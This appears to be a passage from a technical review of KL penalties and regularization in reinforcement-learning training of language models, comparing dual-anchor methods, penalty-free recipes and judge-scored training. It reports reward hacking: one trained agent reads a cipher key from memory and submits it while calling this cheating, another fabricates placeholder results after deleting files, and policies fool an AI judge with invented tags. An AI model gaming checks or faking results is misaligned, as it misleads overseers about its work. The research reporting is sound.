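Yet gradient regularization also helped where the reward was already accurate. On a set of competition maths problems with exact answer checking, accuracy was 57.6% with it and 54.8% without it. In the unregularized run, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% after step 250, while accuracy on the easiest fifth rose slightly. A better-behaved reward model can't explain the higher overall accuracy with gradient regularization, so the method probably improves training in another way too.

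### Two anchors at once

Resets replace one anchor with another. He et al. use two anchors at once, because they think PPO's clip and the KL penalty come into conflict. Early in training, the two limits allow mostly the same policies. As the sampling policy moves away from the original, this overlap shrinks and can exclude a high-reward policy that is only a small, safe step from the current one.

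Their objective puts both ties in one penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[A(x,y)] - \beta\Big(\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + (1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the penalty refers to the original model. Combining the logarithms shows that this equals a single penalty measured from a blend of the two models:

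$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}} = \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{old}}^{1-\alpha}}$$

In the museum example, the original model gave "absolutely" a probability of 2.5% and the sampling policy gave it 50%. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the blend gives it 25% at $\alpha = 0.3$ and 3.6% at $\alpha = 0.9$. The anchor moves with the policy during training, but the original model always has some weight in it.

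The long-run effect is again a weaker tie. If training continued until the policy stopped changing, the sampling policy and the new policy would be the same. The optimum would then be $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\alpha\beta}$, rescaled to sum to 1, as in an ordinary run with a penalty of $\alpha\beta$.

He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for helpful dialogue with standard PPO and with two variants that have the double penalty. One variant drops the clip and the other keeps it:

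| | PPO | Two anchors, no clip | Two anchors, with clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| α | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Long-run tie to the original, αβ | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wins against the original | 80.9% | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Wins against PPO | – | 58.5% | 60.4% |

Both variants clearly beat PPO, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second anchor, because the variants also had a looser tie to the original model, a higher learning rate and fewer passes over each batch. The better variant kept the clip and put 90% of its penalty on the original model, which makes it close to ordinary PPO with different settings. If the clip and the penalty seriously interfered with each other, the variant without the clip should have done better.

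If the program computed penalties only once per batch, at sampling time, as PPO programs normally do, the second part of the penalty was always zero. The model that judged the answers, Qwen2-72B, had also scored answers during training, so its judgments could not show whether the policies had learned to exploit its mistakes.

The team's main method, dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR), faced a harder test. It trains the policy to imitate its own responses, with a weight for each one:

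$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha} e^{A(x,y)/\beta},\;20\right\}$$

DAR gives a response more weight if it scored well and less if the original model would rarely have written it. Its code divides advantages by their standard deviation, and the main setting for β was 0.05. While the policy is still close to the original, a response 0.15 standard deviations above average therefore reaches the maximum weight of 20, and one 0.15 below average gets a weight of 0.05. As a result, DAR comes close to imitating the better responses and ignoring the rest.

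With GPT-5.1 as an outside judge, DAR beat the original model in 82.6% of comparisons on average across three tasks, compared with 76.7% for the next best method and 65.0% for PPO. Its lead was smaller with a reward model trained on human preferences, at 54.2% to 52.3%. These results support the method as a whole, of which the double anchor is only one part.

The team also varied $\alpha$. Answers improved and grew longer as the tie to the original loosened, until the tie reached zero. With no tie, the policy wrote needlessly long responses, and 8% of them never ended. A weak tie to the original was enough, but keeping the policy close to the sampling policy was not enough on its own.

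### Recipes without a penalty

Developers of reasoning models have gone further and removed the penalty. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two open recipes from 2025, trained without one, and Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as other examples from that year. Lambert reports that GLM-5 dropped it in 2026 "to accelerate RL improvement", and that the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. (Ackermann and colleagues list Kimi K2 among the models that kept the penalty. The two accounts may be using the term differently, since some methods penalise change from the sampling policy instead.)

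The main argument for removing the penalty is that a rule that checks a final answer, unlike a learned reward model, stays equally accurate however far the policy moves from the original model. Lambert gives this as the reason the penalty now plays a smaller role.

Long responses also make the penalty large. Suppose a policy differs from the original by 0.05 nats per token and writes solutions of 5,000 tokens. The total divergence is 250 nats, so at β = 0.01 a penalty in the reward would subtract 2.5 points, while a correct answer adds only 1. In principle, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time can solve it every time at a divergence of only 2.3 nats, if it keeps its own correct solutions in the same proportions. Real training changes the model much more than that, for example by making its reasoning longer, and the penalty applies to all of these changes.

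Removing the penalty also saves computation, because the program no longer has to keep a second model in memory and run it over every response. Training on the policy's own samples partly has the same effect as the penalty, since it tends to find solutions near the original model. The healthy run in Lambert's lecture had a β of zero for about a million responses.

Some reasoning training still uses the penalty. ProRL kept it and reset the reference model, and in Shah and colleagues' experiments a small β stabilised asynchronous training. All the recipes named here come from developers who publish their models' weights; closed laboratories disclose much less. OpenAI gave full settings for InstructGPT in 2022, but a year later Sun and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept the code behind their RLHF models private.

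### The TMax experiment

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) directly tested the penalty in agent training. They trained Qwen models to complete tasks by typing commands in a terminal. Each task allowed up to 64 tool calls, and automated tests at the end determined the reward. Training was fully asynchronous and used Divergence PPO to limit how far the model moved from the sampling policy.

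Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. According to co-author Lambert, adding a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The final recipe therefore sets β to zero.

The team fixed the causes of instability instead. It computed the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, which reduced the mismatch between the training and inference engines. It also sampled 32 responses to each task instead of 8, and made the simulated computers more reliable. That last change alone could let a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps train smoothly to 1,000. In this project, the KL penalty had been limiting instability caused by engineering faults, and fixing those faults did not lower the reward.

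Training without the penalty raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 29.6%. It didn't damage the other skills the team tested. The score on a set of real software bugs rose from 46.2% to 55.3%, and the score on competition maths, with access to the terminal, rose from 72.2% to 93.3%. Both skills are close to what the training taught, so the results are weak evidence about abilities such as translation or conversation.

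The tests were not a perfect measure of success either. Ivison and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to inspect their original 14,601 tasks. It classified 76.4% as having tests too weak to ensure a correct solution and another 10.9% as giving away the answer. The team then used the same model to repair the tasks it could, which corrects the reward instead of restricting the policy. Training on the repaired tasks raised the score on an easier benchmark, Terminal-Bench Lite, from 59.8% to 65.6%.

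Some cheating remained. In one evaluation task, the trained agent was supposed to break a cipher but read the key from the program's memory. It described this as cheating in its reasoning but submitted the answer anyway. In another task, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, made placeholder files with the same names and filled in the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero, but weaker tests during training could have rewarded them.

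### When another model gives the score

The case for keeping some restraint is much stronger when a language model gives the score. Ackermann and colleagues ran the same school maths training twice, once with a rule that checked the answer and once with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. The judge saw the correct answer and rated each solution from 1 to 5. These are the accuracies on new problems:

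| Source of the reward | Policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty held back the smaller policy and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability without the penalty. Policies trained this way learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The judge's scores rose while true accuracy fell. The penalty prevented the collapse, but accuracy was still 17 points lower than with the rule.

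The team ran the larger policy only once per method and didn't tune β for these tasks, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The judge was also small by current standards and no larger than the policy it was judging. A stronger judge would make fewer mistakes for the policy to exploit. But the drop from 37.5% to 1.9%, even though the judge had the correct answer, is a strong reason not to remove the penalty merely because a task has checkable answers.

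The AlpacaFarm results also support using the penalty with learned reward models, where it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.2% to 52.8%. Sun and colleagues' adapter runs are the main exception, but they were short. Gao and colleagues found that early stopping can replace the penalty, but the developer then has to measure true quality often enough to stop in time. When those checks are slow or expensive, a modest penalty is an easy safeguard, provided the developer tunes it for the reward scale in use.
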